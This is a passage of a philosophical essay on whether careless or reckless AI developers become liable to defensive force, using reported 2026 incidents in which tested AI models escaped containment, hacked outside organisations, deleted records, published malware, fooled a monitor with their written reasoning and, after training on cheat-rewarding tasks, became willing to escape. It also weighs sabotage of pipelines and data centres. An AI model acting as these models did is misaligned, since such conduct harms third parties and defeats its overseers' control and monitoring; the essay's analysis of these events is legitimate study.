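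Bowen and Goodrich's view may also help with cases where a risk causes no harm. If a company takes a 1% risk of killing a million people and its system proves harmless, it may not have wronged anyone, unless exposing people to a risk is itself a wrong. They judge whether an act is permissible by the facts, but say their argument would also work if we judged it by the evidence. On the evidence, taking such a risk just to make money is surely impermissible. So a reckless company could meet their condition for liability even though its system was harmless, while a company whose evidence justified the risk could not.

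## The AI break-ins of 2026 and liability for carelessness

Some developers endanger people by carelessly failing to check something, without knowingly risking anyone's safety. Between July and September 2026, the largest American AI companies disclosed a series of incidents that seem to fit this description. During security tests, their models got into the computer systems of organisations unconnected to the tests.

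### What the companies disclosed

Before a company releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack, to find out what safeguards the model needs. In a common kind of test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The company usually switches off the safeguards that stop customers from misusing the model, to see what the model can do without them.

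On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Its rival Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models entered outside systems, and in August the company found a fourth, which had happened in January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online.

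The security firm Irregular had built those tests. It also ran the tests in which a Meta model hacked another company and those in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Meta disclosed its incident through outlets such as CTV News on 5 August, and Google confirmed the Gemini incidents on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular traced the Gemini incidents to the same security problems as the other companies' incidents.

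The break-ins did limited harm. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from one company and deleted some of its records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in the hour or so before it was taken down, and the model then entered a security company's database. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Google says that Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it recognised that a target was real. None of the companies reported injuries.

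Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its mind in September, after re-running parts of the tests with altered evidence. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and that the models were reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

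A model's reckless behaviour does not by itself make the company reckless. It matters to the developers' liability mainly to the extent that they could have foreseen it, and Anthropic had already published milder examples of both faults. For instance, an earlier model had used its computer access to search for users' passwords and keys.

### Accident, negligence or recklessness

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal law, distinguishes the two kinds of carelessness by whether the person was aware of the risk. Someone is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent if he should be aware of such a risk but is not. In both cases, his conduct must fall grossly short of how a reasonable or law-abiding person would act in his situation. A landlord who reads that his boiler is leaking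 gas and does nothing is reckless. If it never occurs to him to have the boiler inspected, he is negligent. If he has it inspected every year and it leaks through a crack that no inspector could have found, the leak is an accident.

The companies' best argument for calling the break-ins accidents is that the targets were supposed to be fictional. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew the machines were online. It also admits that a test containing only fictional scenarios can look low-risk.

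But somebody could have checked the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. An open connection was also a realistic possibility. A source quoted by Sabin said that such tests typically allow internet access, and that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A reasonable person would surely have checked what a powerful model could reach before telling it to attack something.

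So "negligence" seems the right word in its everyday sense. Whether the lapse was gross enough to meet the Model Penal Code's standard is less clear, partly because the size of the risk is hard to judge. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That is a small risk for a single run, but a company planning 141,006 runs should expect about six break-ins. Since the same people were responsible for all the tests, it is fairer to judge them by the risk across the whole series.

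The companies might reply that everyone in the industry tested models this way. American courts have long rejected that as a complete defence. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand found the owners of two tugboats at fault for losing their barges in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but Hand thought a whole trade could lag behind in adopting sensible precautions.

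Showing that the companies were reckless would require more evidence than they have published. It would have to show that somebody thought of the open connection and went ahead anyway. Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), an American senator, asked Meta questions that would help settle this, such as whether its staff monitored the tests as they ran and followed the company's own standards. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test and that the model then took unauthorised actions online. These testers knew about the connection, so the question is whether they had good enough reasons and precautions to justify it.

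### Whether an unnoticed risk can make someone liable

In a variant of the earlier ventilator case, the developer was careless. She ran a test without checking whether the machine was online, and it never occurred to her to check. Her system escaped and is about to switch off a patient's ventilator, and only a missile that kills her will save him. On McMahan's responsibility account, she was liable even when she was careful, and her carelessness strengthens the case against her. On Ferzan's culpability account, her liability depends on whether she is to blame for a risk she didn't notice.

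Ferzan defends this account in *Culpable Aggression* (2012). If a man knowingly chooses to endanger someone for a bad reason, he has no complaint when his victim makes him bear the harm instead. Someone who did nothing blameworthy does have a complaint, however unlucky the victim is. Ferzan accepts that harming innocent people in self-defence is sometimes permissible, but the justification must be something other than their liability.

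Unlike many people, Ferzan does not assume that a careless developer is to blame. *Crime and Culpability* (2009), which she and Larry Alexander wrote with Stephen Morse, argues that people are culpable only for risks they are aware of taking. It describes two parents who start running a bath for their small child just before a dinner party. Guests arrive, the parents forget about the bath, and the child drowns. Had they remembered, they would have rushed upstairs. Alexander and Ferzan think that nothing the parents chose to do after forgetting showed too little concern for the child, because they no longer had the danger in mind.

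Alexander and Ferzan also criticize the idea of a reasonable person who would have remembered. A person with all the parents' thoughts and distractions would forget too, while a person who knew everything would never make a mistake, and by that standard everyone who makes one is negligent. They see no principled way to choose which of the parents' characteristics the reasonable person should share.

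The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic defence of blaming people for negligence. He imagined a workman on a roof who throws old slates into a busy street without looking. Hart argued that "I just didn't think" is a poor excuse if the man had a normal capacity to think about what he was doing and a fair opportunity to use it. Alexander and Ferzan would reply that a general capacity to remember is no help at a moment when nothing prompts us to use it.

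This reply is much stronger for a distracted parent than for a company. An organisation does not have to rely on anyone's memory, because it can write a checklist or have a second person confirm each step. After the break-ins, Anthropic asked its outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test environment was sealed, and it could have asked them earlier. Hart's fair opportunity therefore lasted for months and was open to many people.

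If Alexander and Ferzan are right, the careless developer is no more liable than if she had checked everything. A company whose staff never thought about safety would also be better protected than one whose staff studied the risks and made a bad decision. This result is uncomfortable, but it may be rare, since people who work with dangerous systems usually have some idea that they are dangerous.

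Ferzan discusses this kind of vague awareness in *Opaque Recklessness* (2001). A driver who swerves across three lanes might think only "this is dangerous", without picturing a collision with any particular car. Ferzan counts him as reckless because he chose, without a good enough reason, to do something he regarded as dangerous. Staff who switch off a model's safeguards and instruct it to attack a target also know that this is dangerous. Anthropic wrote in its July report that such testing is safe only if it is properly contained.

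But careful drivers also know that driving is dangerous, and Ferzan does not think that makes them liable. An engineer who believed that Irregular had sealed off the test would have thought that someone had already dealt with the danger. An engineer who suspected that nobody had checked, and started the test anyway, would be more like the man changing lanes. A large organisation can have hundreds of people who all believe that someone else has dealt with the danger, and on Ferzan's view none of them is liable, even though the organisation as a whole is plainly careless.

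### Skipped tests and unread logs

Another way to blame people for what they do in ignorance is to blame them for the ignorance itself. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and so damages its eyes. He doesn't know this is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read his medical journals as he should have. Smith calls his failure to read them a "benighting act" and the treatment that follows an "unwitting act". If the doctor is to blame for harming the baby, it is because he is to blame for his ignorance.

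Skipping a safety test can be a benighting act, and so can failing to read the records of one that was run. If somebody had read the record of the run in which the January break-in happened soon afterwards, Anthropic and Irregular could have discovered that the machines were online. They might then have prevented the break-ins that began in April, and possibly Google's in May.

The records would have been hard to read, since the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each and there were a great many of them. But a company with powerful language models doesn't have to rely on human readers. Once Anthropic decided to search thoroughly, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. However, its smaller search in July had missed the January incident, so even a company that checked its logs conscientiously might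 have overlooked it.

In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Gideon Rosen argues that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame for acting in ignorance. He thinks people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant, and they are to blame for that only if they are to blame for whatever they did to cause it. If they did that in ignorance too, we have to go back further, until we find something they did while knowing it was wrong. We rarely know enough about people's past thoughts to be sure there was such an act.

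Suppose a manager decided in January to have her team read only a tenth of the logs. If she thought, "We ought to read them all, but the release is next week", Rosen's search for the source of blame ends with her. If she thought the logs were unimportant because the targets were fictional, we have to ask whether she was to blame for thinking so, and she may never have come across any reason to doubt it.

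A person who dismisses a warning is easier to blame than one who never received it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed alerts about flawed training tasks, which can teach a model to cheat. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the break-ins. To study the effect, it trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, and in simulations the model became willing to escape its test environment and attack other systems. A reviewer who suspected that an alert was right but was too busy to look into it would be reckless, while one who honestly thought it was a false alarm would be at most negligent.

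Holly Smith also asks whether the doctor is to blame for the baby's injury as well as for not reading the journals. The answer could affect how much force is proportionate. Suppose the manager did know she should read every log, but thought the worst that could happen was a leaked password. If she is to blame only for the risk she believed she was taking in January, as Alexander and Ferzan would say, she is culpable only for risking a leaked password. It would be hard to justify killing her for that, even if her decision led to a patient's death.

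All of this makes the culpability account hard for a foreign government to use. The government would have to know what particular people thought months earlier, and the company itself may not know. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem" culture, in which staff look for the causes of a failure without trying to find someone to punish. This encourages people to admit mistakes, but it also makes a company's published report unlikely to identify anyone who is culpable in Ferzan's sense.

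Hart's view is easier to apply, because a government only has to ask what precautions were available and whether the company took them. It also seems more plausible for organisations, which can plan for forgetfulness in ways individuals cannot. A developer who carelessly endangers others should therefore be liable to more defensive harm than a careful one, whether or not she thought about the danger. But failing to check a connection is very different from trying to hurt someone, so the case for killing a merely negligent person is much weaker.

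### Whether a past mistake justifies force now

Suppose a builder carelessly leaves a gas pipe loose on Monday. On Friday the gas is about to explode in his neighbour's flat, and she can save herself only by venting the gas into his workshop, which will wreck the workshop. It seems clear that she may do so, even though the builder is asleep and no longer doing anything careless. Suppose instead that he mended the pipe on Tuesday, and on Friday lightning sets fire to his workshop. His earlier carelessness did not contribute to the fire, so it gives his neighbour no additional right to harm him.

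By the same reasoning, past negligence makes a developer liable to defensive force only while the danger it created continues. When Anthropic discovered the January break-in, the run had been over for months, so destroying the company's computers would have been punishment rather than defence. If some of the danger had outlasted the run, for example because stolen data was still exposed, the company could have been made to pay for securing the data.

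But the same fault was present in test after test between January and July. Suppose that in June an outsider had found it, another test was about to start, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular would answer the telephone. Disabling the test machine would have been defence against a danger that their carelessness was still causing. As with the river researchers' computers, the outsider would not have needed to show that anyone was culpable.

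Past mistakes also affect what a company can later claim not to have known. After July 2026, no large AI company could say that it had never occurred to anyone that a test might be online. Failing to check would now be closer to recklessness than negligence. (A company that had received a specific warning and ignored it would be at greater fault still.)

OpenAI's case is harder to judge because it did respond. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training for two weeks and introduced automated monitoring. The monitors are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must then pause the run unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes (Fortune, 2026). In mid-September the company disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Then, on 20 September, a research model got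 out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed.

OpenAI knew by September that its models could escape, so if it was at fault, it was not because it was unaware of the risk. Whether it was reckless to resume training depends on whether its new precautions were adequate given what it knew at the time. The second escape does not prove that it was reckless, but the failure of the kill switch is evidence that the precautions were inadequate.

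This time OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains them without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. If OpenAI later failed to document this, it could hardly claim that nobody had thought it necessary.

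Anthropic also paused tests and strengthened its defences. It now blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment before they take effect, and it gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to its staff and records. These measures have not entirely removed the danger. In a simulation based on the break-ins, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still took such actions about 30% of the time. One type of monitor Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

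A thorough repair ends the developers' liability because it removes the danger. If the repair is only partial, their liability for the remaining danger depends on how carefully they manage it. If they take every reasonable precaution, they are in the same position as the conscientious driver.

Disclosure does not remove a careless developer's liability, but it can make defensive force unnecessary. If the builder wakes up, remembers the loose pipe and telephones his neighbour, his workshop is still the one that should be sacrificed if the gas cannot be stopped. But his call may let her turn off the gas, so that nobody needs to wreck anything. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July, told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its report on 30 July. People who might be in danger could therefore protect themselves or ask for changes,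 and it would have been very hard to argue that force was necessary.

Google was less open. It learned of its incidents in late July and informed the affected companies, which were most directly at risk, but The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that it felt public disclosure was not required. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises it for keeping quiet for months, although by its own account the delay after late July was less than two months. Irregular says that it told all the AI companies concerned, but governments and the public got no warning, so they could not judge whether Google had repaired the fault.

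Secrecy of this kind cannot by itself make a company liable to force, because it does not create a new threat. But it makes it harder for the company to show that force is unnecessary. However, if governments treated every admission of a mistake as a reason to attack, companies would stop admitting mistakes, and everyone would learn about the next dangerous fault later.

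## Ignored warnings, from carbon emitters to the 2026 lawsuit against AI companies

Leaders of several AI companies have said in public that the technology they are building might destroy humanity. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted these statements in a lawsuit. They asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more powerful models.

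Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The nonprofits also allege that harm has already happened. They say, for example, that OpenAI took days to discover July's break-in at Hugging Face, and that another model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

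The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. They probably say this because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property.

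The California nonprofits suing the AI companies want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would forbid each company to develop or deploy anything more capable than its best system on the day the suit was filed. The other would forbid the companies to let AI systems run research into more capable AI on their own. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

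Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive. He thinks it will be much harder to show that the law allows a court to suspend a whole kind of technology.

The nonprofits are seeking an injunction, which, like defensive harm, aims to prevent harm rather than punish anyone. It would also burden the companies far less than sabotage. If the companies never had a right to impose the risk, perhaps a judge can forbid it even if nobody is liable to defensive harm. But the claim that the companies knew of the danger would also matter to anyone considering harsher measures.

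### What a warning changes

Suppose an engineer tells the owner of a ferry that a weld on the bow door has cracked. The owner takes the ferry out anyway, and 200 passengers will drown unless somebody stops him.

The crack would be just as dangerous if the engineer had kept quiet, so on the causal account the warning makes no difference to the owner's liability. On the responsibility account, the owner was already slightly responsible, since everyone knows that ferries sometimes sink, but the warning makes him much more responsible and so liable to more harm. The warning matters most on the culpability account, because it makes him reckless. Without it he would have been at most negligent, and Ferzan doubts that people are culpable for risks they never noticed.

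The warning can also make the ferry operator liable on Quong's account, because it changes his evidence. Taking out a sound ferry is permissible even if all the passengers keep their rights, but taking out one that is probably cracked, just to collect the fares, would be permissible only if they had no right against being drowned.

If the engineer was mistaken and the weld is sound, the owner threatens nobody. Like the man who pulls the trigger on an empty chamber, he is then liable to defensive harm only if recklessness can make someone liable without a real threat.

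The owner does not have to obey every warning. If he has two other engineers X-ray the weld and they find nothing wrong, he has taken the warning seriously and is not reckless, even if the ferry later sinks. Bethe treated Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere in much the same way, by working out whether it could happen.

How seriously the owner should take a warning depends partly on its source. An experienced engineer deserves more trust than a rival ferry company that wants his passengers. A specific warning like "weld 14 has cracked" also deserves more weight than "ships are dangerous", because it gives him new information he can act on. A photograph of the crack is better evidence than a hunch. But if he could look at the weld himself in ten minutes, even an anonymous note gives him a duty to look. If he cannot check, he has to rely more on the engineer's record and on whether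 other engineers agree.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Prince Harry, whose signature is evidence about public opinion rather than engineering, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the main inventors of modern AI methods.

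A developer could hardly find more credible sources than Hinton and Bengio. But the signatories gave no evidence in the statement and didn't explain which system might cause a disaster or how. They were also warning about a kind of AI that nobody had yet built. A company that had announced superintelligence as its goal could not reasonably ignore the warning, though a company training a small model to design batteries could.

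Experts disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed fears of extinction, and Hetzscholdt calls the lawsuit's claims about existential risk speculative. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. There have been false alarms too. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

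Disagreement among experts gives a developer only limited protection. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 10%, another puts it near zero, and the developer has no reason to trust one more than the other, she should act as if the chance were about 5%. Few people would let a ferry sail with that chance of sinking, even if engineers disagreed about the risk.

However, these estimates are about AI in general. A 5% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe could mean a tiny chance for any one training run. To show that a particular company is reckless, we need a warning about what that company is doing. The July break-ins were such a warning for the whole industry, since any company could check whether its test machines were online. No comparable check would show whether people could control a superintelligence. The lack of such a check is a reason for a company to be more careful,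 just as the owner would have reason to delay the ferry if nobody could inspect the weld.

### Developers who admit the danger and developers who deny it

Suppose two companies are about to launch equally dangerous systems after running identical tests. The head of the first says publicly that her system has a 10% chance of killing a million people. The head of the second has read the same research and sincerely believes such fears are nonsense.

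The two directors are equally liable on the causal account, and also on Quong's account, which depends on their evidence and not on what they believe. McMahan would hold both responsible if both ought to have seen the risk, though he might think the first is liable to more harm. On the culpability account, it could be that only the first is liable, because the first director is reckless unless something justifies the launch, while the second might not be culpable at all.

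The first director is reckless because of her belief, so this doesn't penalise her candour, although it may look that way. She would be just as reckless if she kept her belief to herself, and people abroad would lose the chance to protect themselves. But recklessness is hard to prove, because outsiders learn what directors believe mostly from what they say. If governments or courts treated frank statements as confessions, company lawyers would tell directors to stop making them. American evidence law deals with a similar problem. In California, for example, someone who falls on a broken step cannot use the owner's later repair to prove negligence. The rule exists partly because owners might otherwise leave steps broken, and it doesn't cover predictions.

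Judging both directors by the evidence available to them, as Hart's view of negligence suggests, would help, because neither would gain by refusing to believe a well-supported warning. This works well for dangers like the break-ins, where the evidence is good, but less well for extinction, because someone who agrees with LeCun after reading the research is not obviously careless.

The quotations in the lawsuit show that neither Altman nor Amodei can claim the danger never occurred to him, but they also prove less than they seem to. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed. Amodei's 25% was an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole, not an admission that the next Claude model has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. He could consistently believe that his company reduces the overall risk, as in the race argument.

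Critics can object to what a company does after giving a warning without objecting to the warning itself. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* describes an open letter in which dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned about threats from AI. JB Branch of Public Citizen replied that the industry could not fight "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then "cry for help". If Branch is right about the lobbying, these companies are disclosing a danger while trying to keep regulators from inspecting it.

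But a company can also be sued for trying to act on the warnings. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in two states have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, alleging that they broke competition law by publicly agreeing to develop AI more slowly. The four are therefore defendants in one lawsuit for continuing development and in another for agreeing to slow it. If the antitrust suit succeeded, it would be harder to blame them for failing to slow down together, though each could still stop alone.

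### Blowing up a pipeline to defend other people

None of the philosophers discussed here has asked whether ignoring warnings makes AI developers liable to defensive harm. The closest argument is about climate change. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, argues that destroying a polluter's property can be a way of defending other people.

Arridge starts by claiming that runaway climate change will severely harm many present and future people. Some large companies contribute enormously to it, and they are culpable because they have long known that their activities are harmful and avoidable. Oil companies funded much of the earliest climate science, then used it to plan drilling in the melting Arctic and to raise their rigs above the rising sea. People who culpably and wrongly harm others are liable to effective and proportionate defensive harm. Blowing up a pipeline can be effective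 and proportionate, so there is a justification for doing it, although harm to bystanders or other considerations might outweigh it.

This argument avoids the main dispute about liability because it relies only on the premise that culpably and wrongly harming people is enough to make someone liable. Arridge says no philosopher of self-defence denies this. So the argument could apply to a reckless AI company whichever account of liability is right, but not to a careful one.

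Arridge also treats companies as agents, because a board's decision belongs to the board as a whole and not just to its members. On this view, if hundreds of people at a careless AI company each assume that somebody else has dealt with the danger, the company could be culpable even if none of its staff were. Its culpability might justify destroying its computers, but it would not make any employee liable to be killed.

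A company might answer that competition leaves it little choice. Arridge replies that the largest polluters lobby for the laws that govern their markets, so they are partly responsible for the competitive pressure they face. The same could be true of AI companies that have lobbied against regulation.

The comparison is weakest at Arridge's first step. Carbon dioxide is already warming the planet, and climate scientists overwhelmingly agree about this, so Arridge can say in a footnote that a polluter's ignorance would itself be culpable. An AI catastrophe is only predicted, and experts disagree about the prediction. If liability depends on the facts, an oil company may already be liable, while an AI company whose system turns out to be harmless was never liable, unless recklessness alone is enough for liability. The break-ins of 2026 did happen, but deleted records and stolen passwords justify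 only a modest response.

### Many small contributions

Arridge mostly avoids the problem of small contributions by choosing large polluters, citing an estimate that 100 companies produced 71% of greenhouse gas emissions. The figure comes from the 2017 *Carbon Majors Report*. It covers only industrial emissions, and most of it comes from customers burning the companies' fuel. Arridge still attributes these emissions to the companies because they could have moved to cleaner energy more easily than their customers.

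But a saboteur stops only part of a company's output. Suppose a pipeline carries 100,000 barrels of oil a day. Burning that much oil for a year releases nearly 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.04% of what humanity emits. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes causes one extra death by the end of the century. On that rough estimate, closing the pipeline for a year would save about 3,500 people. If other producers replaced nine-tenths of the oil, the closure would still save about 350.

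In the bath case, taking away one of the helpers' 110 one-litre jugs saves nobody, because 100 litres are enough to drown the victim. A rescuer would have to take 11. Climate change has no single threshold like this. Each extra tonne of emissions makes the harm slightly worse, so destroying one pipeline can help even if nobody destroys another.

The cases also differ in how much each contributor is responsible for. The helpers know they are joining in a murder, so each may be responsible for all of it. Oil companies sell their fuel separately, and on Bazargan's view people who act separately may be responsible only for their own parts. The pipeline owner's part is still thousands of deaths. The owner of an ordinary car, which emits roughly five tonnes a year, is responsible for about a thousandth of a death each year. Puncturing the car's tyres might be proportionate, but it would prevent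 almost none of that harm. Arridge mentions puncturing the tyres of large cars as a form of sabotage but leaves readers to decide whether the argument applies to individuals.

An AI catastrophe might come from a single system, in which case the company that built it would be responsible for much more than a small share. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%, and stopping one company reduces it to 7.8%. Each company, unlike a helper at the bath, therefore makes a real difference to the danger, but stopping one leaves most of it in place. The reduction would be even smaller if the other four hired its researchers and took on more risk.

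Many employees of a company are more like the helpers. If a technician who replaces broken chips resigned, the company would hire another within weeks, so harming her would achieve as little as taking one jug, even if she knew about the danger. Destroying the chips would probably cause a longer delay and hurt nobody.

### Whether sabotage is necessary and who may carry it out

Arridge thinks the usual necessity condition is too strict. Suppose a man attacks you and you can stop him with a hard blow. He is so ticklish that stroking his cheek with a feather would also stop him, but you have no way of knowing this. Arridge thinks the attacker is liable to the blow even though it isn't the least harmful way to stop him. Arridge requires only that defensive force be effective, which depends partly on what the defender knows and how likely each option is to succeed. Sabotage might then be permissible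 even if years of peaceful protest could achieve the same result, because protest is less likely to work.

The feather case shows that defenders don't have to use gentler options they couldn't have known about, but it doesn't justify ignoring the ones they do know about. Someone fighting off an attacker has only a moment to think, while climate activists and governments have years to compare lawsuits, protests and sabotage.

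Suppose a lawsuit has a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous training run and sabotage has a 60% chance. If the run starts in two years, the company's opponents can sue first and still have time for sabotage, so sabotage isn't yet necessary. If the run starts tomorrow, they have time for only one, and sabotage's higher chance of success could justify its greater harm when many lives are at stake.

Sabotage can work directly, by stopping the harmful activity, or indirectly, by frightening investors. Breaking a pipeline stops the flow of oil, whereas a fire at a data centre can delay a training run but will not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. Arridge thinks the history of the suffragettes and the anti-apartheid struggle gives reason to doubt that sabotage would turn the public against the climate movement. Another risk with AI is that companies under attack would become more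 secretive and publish fewer warnings.

Arridge sees no reason why only victims should be allowed to act, since an attacker's liability also counts in favour of a stranger who defends the victims. But the victims may have to consent, or at least not refuse. Nearly everyone alive could be a victim of an AI catastrophe, and many of them want the medicines that AI might produce. A saboteur cannot ask them all, and some would surely refuse.

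Letting anyone act also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose destroying a certain data centre would do more harm than good, and 100 groups could do it. If each group independently has a 3% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one will is about 95%. The nonprofits have instead left the decision to a court, where the companies can present their own evidence. A higher court could lift a California injunction if the judge had made a mistake, though the injunction would not stop foreign rivals.

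## Iraq's weapons inspections and the developer who refuses to be examined

A company sued in California has to hand over documents and answer questions, but a government worried about an AI program abroad can usually only ask to send inspectors, and the developer may refuse. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons that turned out not to exist.

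### From the Gulf War to the invasion

In 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and let inspectors check that it had done so. Economic sanctions would continue until it complied. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had already used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, and his scientists had been within a few years of building a nuclear bomb.

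In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) uses captured Iraqi records to reconstruct what followed. Saddam ordered his officials to destroy the weapons in secret and hide the evidence that they had existed. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil told them to declare only what the inspectors already knew. This left Iraq with no weapons and no convincing proof that it had destroyed them. When Kamil defected in 1995, Saddam assumed he would reveal everything, and Iraq admitted far more. But the new admissions proved its earlier declarations false, so the inspectors trusted Iraq even less.

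Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. In November 2002, the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a last chance to comply. Iraq then let the inspectors back in. They found no stockpiles and wanted several more months, but the invasion began on 20 March 2003.

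The American government then sent its own team, the Iraq Survey Group. Duelfer, who later led the group, recalls in *Finding the Truth* that it worked from May 2003 to September 2004. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its final report, the group concluded that Iraq had essentially lost its banned weapons in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks by the mid-1990s. Saddam hoped to rebuild some of them once sanctions ended. The group thought that in the meantime he wanted Iran to believe he might still have them, and that he feared a thorough inspection would expose his weakness.

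Many historians now reject the claim that Iraq was bluffing. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that scholars have found no sign of a policy of bluffing in millions of pages of Iraqi records. In the late 1990s Saddam told a closed meeting of his leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq was stuck because both admitting more and denying everything made an end to sanctions unlikely.

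One reason to prefer the records is that the Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution. It also reported that Saddam never talked openly about bluffing, so the lack of any mention of a bluff in the records proves little. But a leader who wanted to keep Iran in doubt would take a risk by repeatedly telling his subordinates the truth. The historians' explanation seems more likely, though Saddam may have had both motives at different times.

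### What a refusal is evidence of

Suppose a government knows of 100 foreign AI programs and believes that 20 of them are dangerous, but doesn't know which. It asks to inspect them all. If dangerous programs refuse 90% of the time, 18 of the 20 refuse. If harmless programs refuse half the time, 40 of the other 80 refuse. Then 18 of the 58 programs that refuse are dangerous, which is 31%. If harmless programs refuse 10% of the time instead, eight of them refuse, and 18 of the 26 programs that refuse are dangerous, which is 69%.

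Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, how much a refusal should worry the government depends on how often harmless programs refuse. That rate is hard to estimate because the government has to imagine why innocent people might behave suspiciously.

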